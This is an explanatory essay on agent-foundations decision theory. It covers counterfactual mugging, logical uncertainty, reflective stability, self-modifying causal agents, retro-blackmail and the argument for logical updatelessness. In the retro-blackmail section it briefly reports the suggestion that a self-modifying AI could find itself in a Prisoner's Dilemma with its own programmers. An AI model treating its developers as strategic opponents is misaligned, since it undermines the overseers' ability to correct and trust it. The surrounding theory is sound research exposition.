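# Would self-modifying agents choose logical updatelessness? The argument from reflective stability

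## Counterfactual mugging, updating and uncertainty about mathematics

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. Usually, an agent that can learn something for free before choosing should do so. One exception is when someone else's behaviour depends on how the agent would choose once it knew more. The agent can then do better, on average, by settling on a plan early and keeping to it even after the plan starts to look bad.

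Logical updatelessness is the most demanding version of this idea. A logically updateless agent follows the plan that looked best given its early guesses about mathematics, even after it has worked the mathematics out. The notion comes from agent foundations, a small research field that studies idealised reasoners, including programs that can rewrite their own code. It grew out of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about an ordinary coin toss.

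### The ordinary coin

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a being called Omega that predicts people's decisions reliably and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer has no other consequences. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which a copy of you receives the $10,000.

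Before the toss, paying looks like an excellent plan. Weight each outcome by its probability and add:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Someone who plans to refuse gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Once it has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing.

| Plan | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value once you know it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
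| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If *p* is the probability of tails, the plan to pay is worth $10,000 × (1 − *p*) − $100 × *p*. This formula gives both valuations of paying, $4,950 when *p* is 0.5 and minus $100 when *p* is 1. The plan is profitable as long as *p* is below 100/101, or about 99%. So the person who wants to pay and the person who wants to refuse disagree about which *p* to use, though they can agree about the money, the coin and Omega's honesty.

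A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. In Nesov's puzzle only Omega's request calls for an action, so there are two policies to compare. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. An *updateful* agent revises its probabilities on what it learns, then picks the action that looks best by the revised probabilities. On hearing "tails", it moves *p* to 1 and keeps its $100. An *updateless* agent uses its earlier probabilities to find the best policy, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it has observed. It also believes that the result was tails, but it uses this information only to find which action its policy prescribes. It still evaluates the policies with *p* at 0.5, so it pays the $100.

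The established theories disagree about whether to pay. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to pick the act with the best expected causal consequences, and nothing you do after the toss can cause the coin to have landed heads. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry, CDT therefore refuses, and so does evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it would be evidence for. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories due to Wei Dai that choose by expected utility under the prior, pays. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes UDT as the advice to do whatever your earlier self would have committed you to do.

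It does not follow that one should always pay. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose that you will meet exactly one of the two and that your prior gives No-mega a probability of *q*. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33%. How well an updateless agent does therefore depends on how sensible its prior is. This is a minor worry with coins, because nearly everyone agrees on their probabilities.

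Demski and Garrabrant give a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging but that needs no infallible predictor like Omega. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *b* that the card is High. Alice loses *b*² dollars, while Bob's payoff rewards him for stating what he believes. If Alice draws Low and shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob has no other clue, he says one half and she loses 25 cents. So when she sees that her card is Low, she would like to show it.

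But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she is the sort of player who shows a Low card, then a hidden card must be High, so Bob says 1 and she loses a dollar. Showing Low cards costs her 50 cents a game on average, while never showing any card costs her 25 cents. The sensible policy is therefore never to show her card, even though she would lose nothing by showing it whenever it is Low. This argument only requires another player who can predict Alice's behavior well enough to act on it, as poker players can.

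### Uncertainty about a settled fact

In both games the agent is ignorant of an event, and it finds out by looking. An agent can also be uncertain about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program you know but whose output you cannot predict. The output might depend on an input set by a coin toss you did not see, or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which you have not worked out. You could settle the question about the digit by reasoning alone, but no amount of reasoning would tell you how the coin landed.

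This second kind is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is already settled but that the agent has not worked out. Standard probability theory does not allow for it. In that theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows logically from any statement, so a true statement about a digit of pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a reasoner who obeys the theory must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner who obeyed the theory perfectly could not be in any doubt about pi.

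If it is a mistake to give 50% to "the millionth digit of pi is even", it is a strange one. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that someone invited to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives a simpler example. A first-year student has just learned to test formulas with truth tables, and the teacher sets one that happens to be true in every row. The student is surely not irrational to start out unsure, or to grow more confident as each row comes out true.

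Building on Hacking, Pettigrew argues that being rational means doing the best you can with limited resources and from your own limited point of view. The possibilities that count for you are therefore those you have not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Some of them may be logically impossible, even though you are not in a position to know it. Before you compute the millionth digit, "even" and "odd" are both possibilities for you. Computing it rules one of them out, much as seeing that the coin landed tails rules out "heads".

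A probability of 50% is reasonable because five of the ten digits are even, the computed digits of pi divide about equally between even and odd, and you have no shortcut to this particular one. Someone who assigned 90% to "even" for thousands of remote digits, and took bets at those odds, would lose a lot of money. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should assign about 10% to the claim that a given remote digit is a 7, provided there is no quick way to tell. They also constructed an algorithm, a *logical inductor*, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The probabilities that an agent assigns to mathematical statements before working them out are its *logical prior*.

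If a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to a digit, it can also bet on it. A *logical coin* is a mathematical fact used as a coin flip. Nesov replaced the ordinary coin with a logical one in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), a few months after he posed the original puzzle. In the new version, Omega announces that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100 if it were even.

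Vladimir Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, moved the bet to the millionth digit and added that the agent must choose its decision procedure now, while it cannot compute the digit, but will have enough computing power to do so by the time Omega asks for the money. If *p* is now the probability that the digit is even, the old formula still applies. Paying is worth $4,950 to the agent before it calculates the digit and minus $100 afterwards.

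Yet the logical version is harder to accept. An agent that pays on tails gives up money for the sake of something that might have happened, while an agent that pays after computing the digit does so for the sake of something it knows to be contradictory. To such an agent, in Slepnev's words, "the situation looks more like being asked to pay up because 2+2=4". It is not obvious how much this difference matters. Nesov's ordinary coin was deterministic, so heads was never going to happen there either, and the expected gain of $4,950 depended entirely on what the agent did not know when it made its plan. The two cases do differ in how the later agent learns the result. It has to get news of the coin from outside, whereas any agent that keeps thinking for long enough will work out the digit.

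### Binding a later self

Two friends bet on a football match and, before kick-off, give their stakes to a third friend to hold. Each knows that the loser will want the money back. The loser will be thinking clearly by then, and will know more than anyone did before the match. They still give up control of the money, because the bet looks good to both of them and neither would trust the other to pay otherwise.

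Nesov considers the same device for Omega. If you knew about the game in advance, you could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you ever refused to pay. On tails you would then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and you would need no philosophical argument to pay. His puzzle rules this out because you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. The argument from self-modification concerns an agent that has time to prepare, which is in an easier position.

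A program with access to its own code can bind itself without a friend to hold the stakes, because it can alter the part of itself that would later refuse. *Self-modification* is an agent changing how it makes decisions, and a *successor* is the later agent that results when an agent rewrites itself, writes another program or continues thinking. Continued thinking is included because Demski and Garrabrant argue that there is no deep difference between building a new agent that shares your goals and keeping your own goals stable over time. The broad definition matters for logical coins, because an agent that spends another hour working on pi has changed its *p* without changing its code.

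An agent is *reflectively stable* in some trait if, given the chance to change how it or its successors decide, it would not want to change that trait. An agent that wants only to make paperclips is stable in its goal, since a successor that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work, sets a slightly stricter test, requiring that the agent be willing to build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. The entry's example of failure is an agent that accepts any plan expected to turn out well enough. This agent would be willing to build another like itself, but it might be just as willing to build one that always seeks the best plan, so it fails the test.

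That agent is merely indifferent, but a causal decision theorist is supposed to be in a worse position. According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, a causal decision theorist who can self-modify will approve only a successor that is *not* a causal decision theorist. Slepnev extends this line of thought to mathematics in a post that he warns is speculative and probably confused.

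The claim is that a self-modifying agent that has not yet worked out some piece of mathematics would choose a logically updateless successor, one that keeps to the policy that was best according to the logical prior even after it has the proof. If that is right, an agent that is updateful about mathematics is not reflectively stable.

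## Why a causal agent that can rewrite itself would bind its successors

The claim about mathematics is modeled on an older argument about ordinary facts, which is easier to check. Suppose an agent follows causal decision theory (CDT), can rewrite its own code, and knows all of mathematics, so that it can be ignorant only of events, such as how a coin landed or what another player did. Such an agent will often want to stop following CDT, even in a game with no coin and nothing to find out.

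### Playing against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Now let the opponent be an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program, and let the agent know this. The two will make the same move, so they will end up with either 2 each or 1 each. CDT recommends defecting anyway. The copy's move is not an effect of the agent's move, so CDT holds it fixed, with some probability *c* that the copy cooperates:

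Cooperate: 2 × *c* + 0 × (1 − *c*) = 2*c*

Defect: 3 × *c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 2*c* + 1

Defecting comes out ahead by 1 whatever *c* is. The copy goes through the same calculation, and each of them gets 1.

Soares and Fallenstein then let the agent change its program. At time 1 it may rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 the original and the copy may each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play.

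At time 1 the agent can see that if it stays as it is, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the new code will be copied to its opponent, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. The rewrite would cause the opponent's cooperation, so CDT recommends rewriting. The agent cannot do better with a program that exploits the copy, because the copy would have the same program and neither player can tell whether it is the original or the copy. Even if the copy matched the agent's move only 90% of the time, a program that cooperates would get 1.8 on average, while one that defects would get 1.2.

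Suppose the agent misses this chance and considers the same rewrite at time 3. By then, rewriting its own code changes only one of the two players. CDT again holds the other player fixed, so the rewrite would lower the agent's payoff by 1. The agent therefore declines, and so does the copy.

The agent has the same goals at both times and has learned nothing unexpected. In counterfactual mugging, the earlier and later selves disagree because the later one has seen how the coin landed. Here they disagree because the agent can affect the opponent's program at time 1 but not at time 3.

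Soares and Fallenstein define an agent's *optimization target* as its preferences together with its method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent always works this out from the present moment, so its target shifts over time even though its preferences don't change. The agent at time 1 foresees that the agent at time 3 will have the wrong target by the time-1 agent's standard. In this game, the agent at time 1 would pay up to 1 unit to prevent that.

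The same reasoning also applies when the disagreement comes from new information. A causal agent that learns of counterfactual mugging before the coin toss, and before Omega has examined the agent, will write a successor that pays, because paying still looks like the better plan at that point. abramdemski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, considers it straightforward that an agent would become updateless in this way if given the chance.

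### When the rewrite is worth making

This argument depends on four conditions. The agent must foresee the disagreement. It must be able to change its code, and the benefit must outweigh the resources the change takes. The other player must respond to the rewritten program, and no one can be rewarding or punishing the agent merely for rewriting its code.

Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle in this area, shows why foresight matters. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in box A. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent will take only box B, and otherwise she leaves it empty. The agent then takes either box B alone or both boxes. Once the boxes are filled, an agent that follows CDT takes both, because this earns an extra $1,000 whatever box B contains.

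Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, considers a causal agent that learns of Newcomb's problem before the predictor moves. The agent will get $1,000 if it leaves its code alone and $1,000,000 if it adds an exception for this problem, so it prefers to add the exception. An agent that first learns of the problem when the boxes are already in front of it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

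Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* points out that the agent need not know which games are coming, because it can adopt a general rule that covers all of them. It only needs to think it likely enough that some such game will come up. It must also be able to tell what the new program would do, and abramdemski explicitly assumes that it can. An agent that knows all of mathematics can work out what any program will output on any input, but an agent with ordinary limits may find this much harder.

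A game that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen shows how cost and visibility come in. Row moves first and Column second:

| | Column holds back | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row is guarded | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by exploiting Row, whether Row trusts or stays guarded. Row knows this and stays guarded, so both get 2. If Column could bind itself to hold back when Row trusts, Row would trust and Column would get 3, or perhaps 2.8 if the binding device used up 0.2. Column should be willing to give up as much as 1 for such a device.

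But Row has to know about the commitment. If Column resolves to hold back and Row does not notice, Row stays guarded and Column gets 1, its worst result. So a commitment that nobody can see may be worse than no commitment. This problem cannot arise in the copied Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copying itself passes the commitment on. A causal agent facing a predictor needs the prediction to be both accurate and an effect of the rewrite.

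Rewards and punishments can give an agent reason to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers an agent two boxes and threatens to kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between them by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. The superintelligence can read the agent's thoughts, so pretending will not work. An agent with access to its own code would install an exception for that one occasion. Nearly any decision theory would recommend this, so we learn nothing about CDT in particular from the case. A different superintelligence could just as easily reward agents for remaining causal decision theorists.

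To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky considers only problems he calls *decision-determined*, in which the payoff depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides. The copied Prisoner's Dilemma and Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem both qualify. Robert Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

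The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. An agent that valued its own way of reasoning more than any sum of money would reject every rewrite. Yudkowsky grants that such an agent would be consistent, but only trivially. The assumption seems fair, since these agents are supposed to want paperclips or dollars, not to be causal decision theorists.

### The program it writes

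Soares and Fallenstein find that a causal agent that can rewrite itself would stop short of becoming updateless. At any time *t*, CDT recommends a successor that will from then on do whatever would have been best by the agent's causal picture at time *t*. This successor does well in Newcomb's problem and similar games that begin after *t*, but badly in those that began earlier.

Arbital's example is an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. If Omega, the predictor, scans the agent at 8am, the rewrite affects what Omega puts in box B. The agent therefore wants a successor that takes only box B, and this successor gets $1,000,000. If Omega scanned the agent at 6am, the rewrite can't affect what is in box B. The agent calculates that a successor that takes both boxes will get $1,000 more than one that takes only box B, whatever Omega has done.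 So it writes a successor that takes both, and that successor gets $1,000.

Omega is equally well informed in both cases. From the 6am scan, it correctly predicts how the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and what the rewritten agent will do at 9am. The successor treats clones in the same uneven way, cooperating with a clone made after 7am and defecting against one made before, even though the older clone will also gain the power to rewrite itself at 7am and will use it in exactly the same way.

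The successor's choice depends on causal order, for which clock time is only a convenient stand-in. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short entry named after the successor's usual nickname, separates the cases by which program Omega examined. The successor takes one box if Omega examined the successor itself, and both if Omega examined the original agent and deduced what successor would follow. So an Omega that fills the boxes at noon based on a 6am scan still counts as early. Any further programs the successor writes keep the first rewrite as the dividing line.

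The successor is therefore no longer a causal decision theorist in the usual sense, because it keeps commitments that it would have dropped under CDT. But what it will commit to depends on when it happened to first get access to its own code. According to Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce both hold that this kind of inconsistency over time can be rational.

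### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a blackmail case to show that the exception for older predictions can be expensive. They start with a version in which rewriting helps. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that will cost both of them $150 million. Once the researcher releases it, only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

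Once the virus is out, the agent should pay under CDT, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent that would refuse never gets the demand. A causal agent that sees the danger before the researcher obtains its code will therefore write a successor that would refuse, and the researcher will leave that successor alone.

In *retro-blackmail*, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows the agent has this opportunity and uses the original code to predict what it will do. The agent would be better off making itself refuse the blackmail, because the researcher would foresee this and have no reason to release the virus.

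A causal agent sees it differently. Let *r* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. This depends on the researcher's model of the original code, which nothing the agent does now can affect, so the agent treats *r* as the same whether or not it installs the patch that would make it refuse:

Expected loss without the patch: $100 million × *r*

Expected loss with the patch: $150 million × *r*

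By this calculation the patch can only do harm. The agent therefore declines it, the researcher foresees this, and the agent loses $100 million. If the agent is certain that the modelled version of itself will decline the patch, it takes *r* to be 1. Soares and Fallenstein say that it would then even pay $49 million to avoid being patched, since its total loss would be $149 million, which is still less than $150 million.

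UDT instead recommends installing the patch, because it lets *r* vary with the choice. The researcher's model runs the same program as the agent on the same question, so it will give the same answer. If that answer is to install the patch, *r* is 0 and the agent loses nothing. If the answer is to leave it out, *r* is 1 and the agent loses $100 million.

The disagreement over *r* shows how far self-modification takes a causal agent towards UDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as a combination of two ideas. The agent chooses a policy before taking observations into account, and it treats its choice as the output of a program, so that every instance of the program makes the same choice, wherever and whenever it runs. They find that a version of CDT that adopts only the first idea refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in retro-blackmail. A self-modifying causal agent behaves in much the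 same way. Its successor will follow a policy chosen before the observations were made, but it will not coordinate with a model that someone built from the agent's older code.

To gain this advantage, a UDT agent has to work out what would follow if its own program gave an output that it doesn't actually give, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do this.

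Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent would decline the patch even before any blackmailer had obtained its code, because a future blackmailer could still reason from the original version, which predates every decision the agent makes. How much this harms the agent in practice depends on who has that version and can reason well about it. If no copies remained, the agent would have little to fear. Its programmers are the most likely to have a copy, and they know how it works. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent could easily find itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma with them.

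### Agents that go by evidence

An updateful evidential agent does not need to rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. It loses this reason to cooperate when it learns something that makes its choice useless as evidence.

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind even when it can see that both are full. An evidential agent that sees two full boxes takes both, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about what is in box B. The predictor knows this, so the agent will almost always find box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent with advance notice would commit itself to taking one box, and would also pay for a blindfold. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective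 Altruism Forum, adds that such an agent must both understand the game and be able to commit before it learns what is in the boxes.

An evidential agent may want to bind itself even when it expects to learn nothing new. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give half the subjects a soda that unconsciously inclines them to choose chocolate ice cream, and the other half one that inclines them to choose vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. When the ice cream arrives, an evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. If it could commit itself before drinking, its choice would not be evidence about the soda. Chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000,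 so it would bind itself to eat vanilla.

The causal agent's dividing line does not apply to evidential agents. In retro-blackmail, an evidential agent could treat its own decision to install the patch as evidence that the researcher's model will install it too, so it may well escape the blackmail. What it already knows limits the commitments it will make. If it sees that box B is full before it can rewrite itself, it will write a successor that takes both boxes.

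## The argument extended to mathematical facts

The causal agent in the copied Prisoner's Dilemma knew all of mathematics, but a real program does not. A program that cannot yet compute a digit of pi is in much the same position as one that has not yet seen a coin land. It can foresee that its successor will learn the digit and then refuse to pay Omega. If foreseeing this refusal is a good reason to commit the successor to paying when the game depends on a coin, it seems to be a good reason when the game depends on a digit.

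In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov wanted to break down the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a logical truth could not, and in the comments he leaned towards paying. He did not ask what program an agent should write. The question of self-modification came up in March 2012, when Wei Dai posted a problem about bargaining and Slepnev reworked it a week later.

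### Paperclips and staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai (2012) asks you to imagine waking up as an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi and found that it is odd, so it has made a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has put you in charge of it. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and would have put an agent that wants only staples in charge. You check the digit yourself and find that it is odd.

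The staples agent now asks you to hand over the universe. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted to commit to a swap in which whichever of you got control gave it to the other.

| | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Paperclips expected before anyone knows the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10¹⁰ staples | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 0.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Swap | 10²⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples | 0.5 × 10²⁰ |

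The swap is worth ten billion times as much as no deal, both to you and to the staples agent. It would be worth making even if you thought the digit had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being even. But you have checked the digit, so if you hand over the universe now, you will lose 10¹⁰ paperclips and get none in return.

Dai finds both answers uncomfortable. If the staples agent is right, it is unclear where to stop, since you might also have to honor a deal you would have made before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples agent is wrong, perhaps you should have turned the swap down even while you were ignorant, which seems strange given how good the offer was.

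He also gives a more practical case, in which two people building an AI together must decide whose goals it will serve. They could average their goals now with fixed weights, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each of them. Or they could program in both sets of goals and let the AI work out a bargain when it knows more. By the staples agent's reasoning, they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

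In the original problem you never get a chance to make the deal, because you can check the digit from the start. In the comments, Dai proposed a version in which you do get that chance. Omega first explains the rules without revealing the digit, then lets you replace yourself with a different agent while you still can't compute it. Becoming an agent that will hand over the universe then seems right, and Dai asked what decision theory would refuse to do so.

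### A choice of one bit

Slepnev's version involves only Omega and one AI. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, posted on 28 March 2012, the AI has to write a program, P, that will face a counterfactual mugging based on the millionth digit of pi. The AI cannot compute the digit, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI gets whatever P wins and bears whatever P loses.

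P may be complicated, but all that matters in this game is whether it pays when Omega asks, so the AI is choosing a single bit. If it chooses "pay", it gains $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if the digit is even. If it chooses "refuse", it neither gains nor loses. This is an ordinary bet on a digit of pi, and an AI that is willing to bet on digits and thinks odd and even equally likely should take it.

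So P pays after computing the digit, even if the answer is by then as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and even though it knows that no possible world contains the $10,000. Slepnev calls this conclusion "pretty startling" and asks whether there is a way to escape it.

In the comments on Dai's problem, where Slepnev had first sketched the argument, Nesov suggested that a cleverer P could treat the digit like any other observation. It would compute the digit and pay only when paying was to its advantage. Another commenter pointed out that Omega asks for money only when the digit has gone against P. P can therefore infer the result from the request, and its decision to pay can't depend on computing the digit. Nesov agreed that P had only one choice to make, whether to pay or refuse when asked, but he thought it should refuse.

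The cleverer program does make sense for a straight bet, in which someone offers P the same stakes and P may do the calculation before answering. Slepnev (2013), in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, contrasts the two cases. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.) At even odds, the AI would value the possible programs as follows:

| What P does | Straight bet | Counterfactual mugging |
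|---|---|---|
| Accepts, or pays, whatever the digit is | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Refuses whatever the digit is | $0 | $0 |
| Computes the digit and accepts, or pays, only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

In the mugging, a program that pays only if the digit is odd never pays, because Omega never asks for payment when the digit is odd. The AI therefore wants a P that calculates the digit before a straight bet but pays in the mugging. P has to use the true digit for some decisions and evaluate its policy for the mugging by the probabilities the AI held before anyone calculated the digit, so leaving P ignorant of the digit isn't enough.

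### The premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The AI bets on mathematics that it has not worked out in the same way as it bets on events.
2. It values P by its own present probabilities, the ones it has while writing P.
3. Omega responds to P's policy.
4. A reflectively stable agent decides as it would have had P decide.

The premises about betting, present probabilities and Omega are enough to show that the AI will write a program P that pays. The premise about stability extends this conclusion to how the AI itself should decide. P might be the same AI after another hour of calculation. If the AI would write P to pay, but would itself refuse after that hour, it has a reason to replace its later self.

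Agents that already follow UDT have this problem too. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Abram Demski (2016) considers a UDT agent that keeps proving theorems and evaluates its possible actions only in worlds that agree with the mathematics it knows. Once it has proved that the digit is even, it stops considering worlds in which the digit is odd, so it refuses to pay. As Demski puts it, "dumb" agents don't want to become "smart" ones. UDT was supposed to spare agents from having to bind themselves in advance. It succeeds with coins, but an agent that treats digits this way would still want to rewrite itself.

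Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, describes the instability as a change in what the agent cares about. Before it learns the digit, the agent will give up $100 in the world where the digit is even to gain $10,000 in the world where it is odd. Once it learns that the digit is even, it gives no weight to the odd world. It still values money as before, but it makes different trades between worlds, much as an agent with different goals would. On this view, the earlier agent wants to bind the later one for the same reason that a paperclip maximizer would not want to become a staple maximizer.

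#### Betting on unproved mathematics

When Slepnev first sketched the argument in a comment on Dai's post, he conceded that it might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty. An AI that never bet on digits would not have to write a P that pays. But it would have to turn down a straight bet of $100 against $10,000 whenever it lacked the time to calculate. It would also need some other way to decide which unproved conjectures to rely on and which calculations to attempt, because these decisions are also bets on mathematics it has not worked out.

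#### Whose probabilities?

Even if the AI should defer to P, which will know more, it doesn't yet know what P will think of the policy. P is equally likely to find an odd digit, which would make the policy of paying worth $10,000, or an even one, which would make it worth minus $100. The average of these later valuations is $4,950, the same value the AI calculated. P will think badly of the policy whenever Omega asks for the money, but the AI has no reason to plan for that case alone.

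#### What Omega responds to

As with the causal agent, the AI must write P before Omega examines it, so that the choice of program can affect what Omega does. If the digit is odd, Omega must also be able to say what P would have done if the digit had been even. Some commenters on Slepnev's post doubted that this question has an answer.

#### From the program to the agent

Slepnev's first sketch began with the maxim that a good decision theory does whatever it would have precommitted to doing. Under the later post, a commenter asked whether anyone had proved that following this maxim is never worse than not following it. Someone replied that no such proof is possible, because a universe could punish agents for precommitting. Someone else thought the maxim was obviously sound apart from such cases, but hard to state precisely.

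An agent needs the maxim if it never had the chance to write P and has just computed an even digit. An AI that is actually writing P can choose without the maxim, by comparing $4,950 with nothing. Slepnev makes a similar distinction. He thinks a logical prior is very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write. But he takes Dai to be asking what decision theory Dai himself should follow, which Slepnev considers a much harder question.

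### How much doubt the AI needs

Let *q* be the AI's probability, while it is writing P, that the digit is odd. A program that pays will gain $10,000 with probability *q* and lose $100 with probability 1 − *q*. The AI should therefore commit P to paying if

10,000*q* > 100(1 − *q*)

10,100*q* > 100

*q* > 1/101

This is the same boundary as for the coin, where the probability of having to pay had to stay below 100/101. The AI only has to give the favourable parity a probability above 1/101, which is a little under 1%, so it does not need to think the two parities equally likely.

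Suppose the AI cannot compute the digit exactly but can run a quick test that gives the right parity 99% of the time, and the test indicates that the digit is even. If the AI started at 50%, *q* falls to 1%. A commitment to pay now has an expected value of only $1, but that is still positive, so an AI can learn a good deal about the digit and still want to bind P. If the test were right 99.9% of the time, *q* would fall to 0.1%, and the commitment would lose $89.90 on average.

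The AI must also consider why Omega chose this particular digit. A commenter on Nesov's 2009 post objected that Omega could have looked up the digit beforehand, which would give it a reliable way to extract money. Nesov answered that Omega decides to run the game without regard to the digit's value. If the AI isn't sure of this, it should lower *q*. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Omega cheats by playing only with digits it already knows to be even, and a 5% chance that it chooses fairly. Then *q* is 2.5%, and the commitment still has an expected value of $152.50. Refusing would be better only if the chance of cheating exceeded about 98%. However, a program known to pay may attract cheats, so the AI cannot assume that this chance will be the same for every P it might write.

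### What the AI already knows

If the AI has already computed the digit and found it even, *q* is 0. A P that pays would certainly lose $100, so the AI will write one that refuses. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave a much simpler example. If Omega based its game on whether 1 = 1, no agent would have precommitted to paying, because any agent able to consider the offer would already have known the answer.

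Suppose an AI rewrites itself at noon, when it has computed only the first 10,000 digits of pi and knows that the 10,000th is 8. It will write a successor that refuses to pay if Omega uses that digit but pays if Omega uses the millionth. Even if the successor has worked out both digits by one o'clock and is equally certain of each, it will still treat them differently, because the AI knew only the 10,000th at noon. Rewriting at a time *t* therefore makes an agent updateless only about mathematical facts that it learns after *t*.

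The formula gives a strange result if the AI knows at noon that the digit is odd. Then *q* is 1, and a successor that would pay if the digit were even is worth the full $10,000, because Omega will never ask it to pay. The AI should therefore promise to pay if the digit is even, provided that Omega can still make sense of that promise.

An AI can know the digits and still not know which one Omega will pick. Nesov observed that choosing a digit at a random position is perfectly analogous to tossing a coin. An AI that knew the first 10,000 digits would then still give roughly even odds to Omega picking an odd one, and would write a successor that paid. The AI's uncertainty is about an event, so it doesn't depend on gaps in its mathematical knowledge. One commenter on Slepnev's post said he would keep paying even when the fact was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, as long as he could verify that Omega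 had made an honest attempt at randomness.

The limit in time partly answers Dai's worry about where to stop. An agent that rewrites itself has no reason to honour deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2, because it already knew this when it rewrote itself. Slepnev suggested in the comments on Dai's problem that the earliest relevant moment is when a programmer writes the AI. If the programmer knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the AI can take the first as given and still treat the millionth as uncertain when it chooses its policy. Benson-Tilsen likewise sees no harm in building some mathematical knowledge into the prior from the start. The agent will make no commitments that depend on those facts being false, and only facts it learns afterwards can cause its later selves to disagree with it.

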